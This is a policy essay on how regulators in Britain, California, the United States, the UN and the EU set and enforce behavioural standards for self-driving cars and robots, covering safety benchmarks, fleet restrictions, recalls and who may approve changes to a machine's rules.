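Engineers can't turn the word "carefully" directly into code. The Highway Code helps a little by advising drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking at up to 30 miles per hour, and more at higher speeds. A motion planner still needs a number for 45 miles per hour, so the company has to choose one. In effect, the company writes its own detailed rules for meeting the standard, and each is a guess at what a court would accept.

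### Careful and competent

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies heavily on standards. To pass its self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles to guide these judgements. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

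The comparison comes from the law on human driving and sets a higher standard than the average driver meets. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which contains the draft statement, proposes ten principles. They include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

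Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for machines that never get tired. The Department for Transport replied that nobody has defined a higher one, and that going beyond the planned international rules could delay the cars and their safety benefits. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British fleets are too small to produce the necessary data and collision figures arrive only after the cars are on the road. Kalra and Paddock's calculations support both points.

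Assessors would look at how an autonomous vehicle behaves. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework examiners use for learner drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific comparison, with a driver good enough to train as a driving examiner.

In May 2026, Britain proposed explanatory text for the United Nations rules that recognised two ways of applying the comparison. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer could use either a reference driver or a set of behaviours, and would have to explain its choice. The two methods can produce different results. In an invented example, a child steps out 20 metres ahead of a reference driver who needs one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 20 miles per hour, the driver stops in about 15 metres. At 30, the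 driver hits the child at about 21 miles per hour. A car that was travelling at 30 and hit the child at 20 would therefore have done better than the reference driver. Someone assessing behaviour would ask why the car was doing 30 past parked cars, which is similar to the question that the braking data left unanswered in Santa Monica.

Reactions to the draft differ on how firm it should be. Clinch and Chamberlayne write in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that their law firm objects to the phrase "considerate around" vulnerable road users because it sounds weaker than careful and competent. The firm also wanted cars to take active steps to minimise risk, rather than "seek to" minimise it, as in the draft. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the industry body techUK asked for the standard to be applied flexibly, with behaviour judged proportionately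 and in context. Flexibility helps a standard keep up with changing expectations but also makes bad decisions easier to excuse, so publishing the reasons for each judgement would be important.

At the end of 2026, all this was still a draft. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expected the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027. In October, techUK expected a consultation on the wider framework around the turn of the year. The government had made more progress on other parts of the Act. In April it laid regulations on permits for passenger services before Parliament, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). In July it laid regulations that reserve words such as "self-driving" for approved vehicles.

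The Act's monitoring duties are its most useful provisions for dealing with changing values. The government must report every year on how the fleet performs, including how well it meets the principles, and the company behind an authorised vehicle must ensure that the vehicle keeps passing the self-driving test. If expectations of careful driving rise, a car with unchanged software could therefore fall below the standard. A standard should work this way, but no annual report exists yet to show whether officials would notice when a car no longer meets it.

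### Comparing cars with drivers who copy them

Human driving will change while the machines are in use, and the law has to specify whether the human benchmark should change too. A simple average of current drivers would be a poor benchmark. If 1,000 drivers all cover the same distance, and half have one crash per million miles while the other half have three, the average is two. If 400 of the safer drivers then switch to robotaxis, the average for the remaining 600 rises to about 2.7. A fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would go from worse than the average human driver to better, even though neither the fleet's crash rate nor any driver's had changed.

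The "careful and competent" standard mostly avoids this problem because it describes how people should drive. The draft principles add that any human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in comparable places and circumstances. But they don't exclude drivers whom the machines have influenced. On a narrow street, a robotaxi that keeps to 20 miles per hour makes everyone behind it drive at 20. If a fleet of assertive robotaxis led other drivers to leave cyclists less room, recordings of sober, attentive and law-abiding people would show the smaller gap. The company could then cite those recordings as evidence that its cars were careful.

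Regulators could keep recordings from before the fleet arrived and refuse to let the standard fall below them. This would stop the cars from lowering the standard, but it would also preserve whatever people believed in the baseline year. A similar floor set in 1906 would have held American city traffic to about 10 miles per hour. Some pedestrians might have welcomed that, but it would have settled the dispute over the street for everyone who came later. Regulators might do better to lower the standard only after an open decision with stated reasons, and never because driving data had drifted.

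Machines could also raise the standard. If most cars can stop sooner than any person, a court may start to find ordinary human reactions inadequate, and comparing machines with human drivers will eventually be of little use to regulators deciding what a machine should achieve. The Act's second aim, safer roads than there would otherwise be, doesn't depend on human drivers in the same way. But someone would have to estimate how safe the roads would have been without the machines, which gets harder every year they are in use.

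### Restrictions, notices and recalls

California's Department of Motor Vehicles gained more precise powers on 28 April 2026; previously, it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives an example from August 2023, when Cruise robotaxis were blocking emergency crews and freezing at intersections. The department didn't want to take away Cruise's permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. In October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. After claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, the department took away the permit.

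Under the new rules, the department can reduce a fleet's size or hours, limit the roads, speeds or weather in which it drives, or require a person on board. The company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data showing that the problem is fixed. The freeway order against Waymo in November 2026 was one such restriction.

Police can also issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company when its car appears to break a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) dates this power from 1 July 2026, while the California State Assembly gives 1 January, which is before the regulations were final. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the notices as a way to "cite" companies, but they carry no specified penalty.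 The company must send a notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. Police don't have to send the department a copy, so the department depends on companies to report their own violations.

| | State restriction | Police notice | Federal recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | California's DMV | A police officer | The manufacturer, or NHTSA if it orders a recall |
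| Reason | Risk to public safety | An apparent traffic violation | A safety defect, or failure to meet a federal vehicle standard |
| Reach | One company's cars in California | One incident | Every affected vehicle in the country |
| Immediate effect | Limits on where, when or how the cars drive | A report to the DMV | A duty to notify owners and provide a remedy |

Regulators can impose a restriction before anyone knows what is wrong with the software, while a recall is supposed to correct the fault. The two can work together, as they did in 2021 after a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign. Small rounding errors had shut down the car's driving system. California took away the company's permit, and federal regulators accepted its fix for the faulty code in a recall of three vehicles.

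Federal defect law also sets a standard by protecting the public against "unreasonable" risk. This lets NHTSA reject common human habits, as it did with Tesla's rolling stops. But the standard is about safety, so a recall is the wrong remedy when robotaxis keep residents awake by honking at one another. California's restrictions are also primarily for safety problems.

Both systems rely on acting after cars are in use. Manufacturers certify their own new cars, so NHTSA doesn't approve them before sale, but it can investigate quickly. The agency opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times. California does require a permit in advance, but the 50,000 test miles it requires for a light vehicle at each phase are less than 0.02% of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

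Congress has debated a national law on autonomous vehicles since 2017, when the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which later lapsed in the Senate. One dispute has been over how far federal law should override state law. The federal government usually regulates vehicle design and the states regulate driving, a division that made sense when a person did the driving. In a driverless car, the software is both part of the vehicle and its driver, so a state that limits how the car drives can seem to be regulating its design.

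### The United Nations rules

A United Nations forum in Geneva voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, but the vote didn't bring them into force. A formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the 62 countries in a 1958 agreement six months to object to draft Regulation No. 185. The regulation was therefore still pending at the end of 2026. It is due to be adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries, meaning at least 13, object.

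The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum added identical rules to two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong to a separate 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, so a car approved in Japan isn't automatically allowed on American roads, even though the United States voted on the rules. Britain plans its own authorisation process on top of international approval, which would let it check whether a car suits British roads.

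The rules are closer to a standard. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* says they emphasise a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, rather than a single performance figure. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in service and have their safety management audited. A regulator can ask for a better argument when expectations rise, whereas a fixed test would need rewriting. But the manufacturer writes the first version of the argument, and a small regulator may struggle to challenge it.

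### Robots after they are sold

No rules for robots are as comprehensive. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation comes closest to assigning responsibility for changes made after sale. It applies from January 2027, so an older directive still governed machinery at the end of 2026. Under the regulation, a "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require new protective devices, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, except for private owners who modify machines for their own use.

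A care home that reprogrammed a lifting robot to move twice as fast might have to certify the robot as if it were the manufacturer. The actual manufacturer could make the same change in a planned update without triggering this provision, though it would still have a general duty to keep the product safe. An update that let a household robot film in the bedroom wouldn't trigger it either, because filming creates no mechanical danger. Privacy law may cover the recording, but hardly any rules cover robot behavior that is only rude.

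Technical standards have similar limits. ISO 13482 deals with the physical hazards of personal care robots. In 2025, an international working group was drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that must actively balance, including humanoids. These robots need their own standard because cutting the power, the usual emergency stop, can make a two-legged robot fall on somebody. Such standards change slowly and contain little about manners.

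Local and state rules deal more directly with pavements, and they differ widely. In 2017, San Francisco limited delivery robots to a few test permits and 3 miles per hour. Pennsylvania allowed 12 miles per hour on pavements in 2020. A robot moving at 12 miles per hour has 16 times the kinetic energy of one of the same weight moving at 3. United Nations rules don't resolve these differences, because UN expert groups have concluded only that delivery robots may need their own vehicle category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

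### Who may approve a change

A company may want its delivery robots to pass people at half a metre instead of a metre, because the food gets cold while they wait for wider gaps. The company's own approval isn't enough for a change like this, because it gains from faster deliveries while other people bear the discomfort. There is good reason to let it make urgent repairs alone, since it knows best how the robots steer and stop and can install changes overnight.

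An owner has a better claim to change a robot's rules inside a private home, where much of what the robot does affects only the household. That claim weakens when guests, cleaners or carers come in. A restaurant that owns a delivery robot has no more authority over pedestrians than the robot's maker does.

City officials know the local pavements, and residents can vote them out. Cities also deal with the consequences when machines fail. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes, and the mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally. California's new rules require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. The rules also let local officials close an area to robotaxis during an emergency, and companies must direct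 their cars to leave within two minutes.

Giving cities permanent control over how the machines behave is riskier. If each city could choose among three values for each of five settings, a company might have to test 243 combinations, and pedestrians would have to learn new habits in every town. A city could also favour local businesses over visitors. The trade association techUK argues that local consent for passenger services in London works best when it is aligned with the national framework. Its members would benefit from uniform rules, but the concern about testing is sound.

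National regulators can demand data, employ specialists and protect people in cities that would accept too much risk. But they are slow. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024 and won't have an approved statement of principles until 2027 at the earliest. National regulators may also miss local problems or get too close to the few companies they deal with.

The people on the pavement have the best moral claim to change a machine's rules, since they bear the risk and never chose the machine. But they can't all approve a software release, and whoever turns up to a meeting may not represent the rest. Riders and bystanders can also disagree about the cars. In a survey cited by the California State Assembly, 72.5% of people riding in driverless cars trusted their safety, but only 51% of San Francisco's pedestrians and cyclists trusted the cars. Britain's government held six public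 workshops on its safety standard, where people could readily describe careful driving but often found "careful and competent" ambiguous. Panels like these could judge whether a half-metre gap feels acceptable, provided they include wheelchair users and blind pedestrians, while engineers judge whether the robot can keep to it reliably.

A national regulator could set a minimum, and cities could ask for more within a range that the company has already tested. A city could then require a robot to leave 1.2 metres of room, but could not let it leave only half a metre. Speed limits already work this way, varying from street to street without cars having to be redesigned. The approach works less well where more caution in one respect means less safety in another, as when a robot that has to leave extra room blocks a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement.

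The bodies that may tighten a rule also needn't be the ones that may relax it. California roughly follows this pattern. Local officials can clear an area and the state can restrict a fleet, but the company has to produce evidence before the state lifts a restriction. This is sensible when a mistake could injure somebody. But over the years, restrictions from several bodies could pile up until the machines were of little use, with each body reluctant to take the blame for removing its own. An emergency closure avoids this by ending with the incident. Longer restrictions could have an expiry date, so that somebody would have to justify renewing them.
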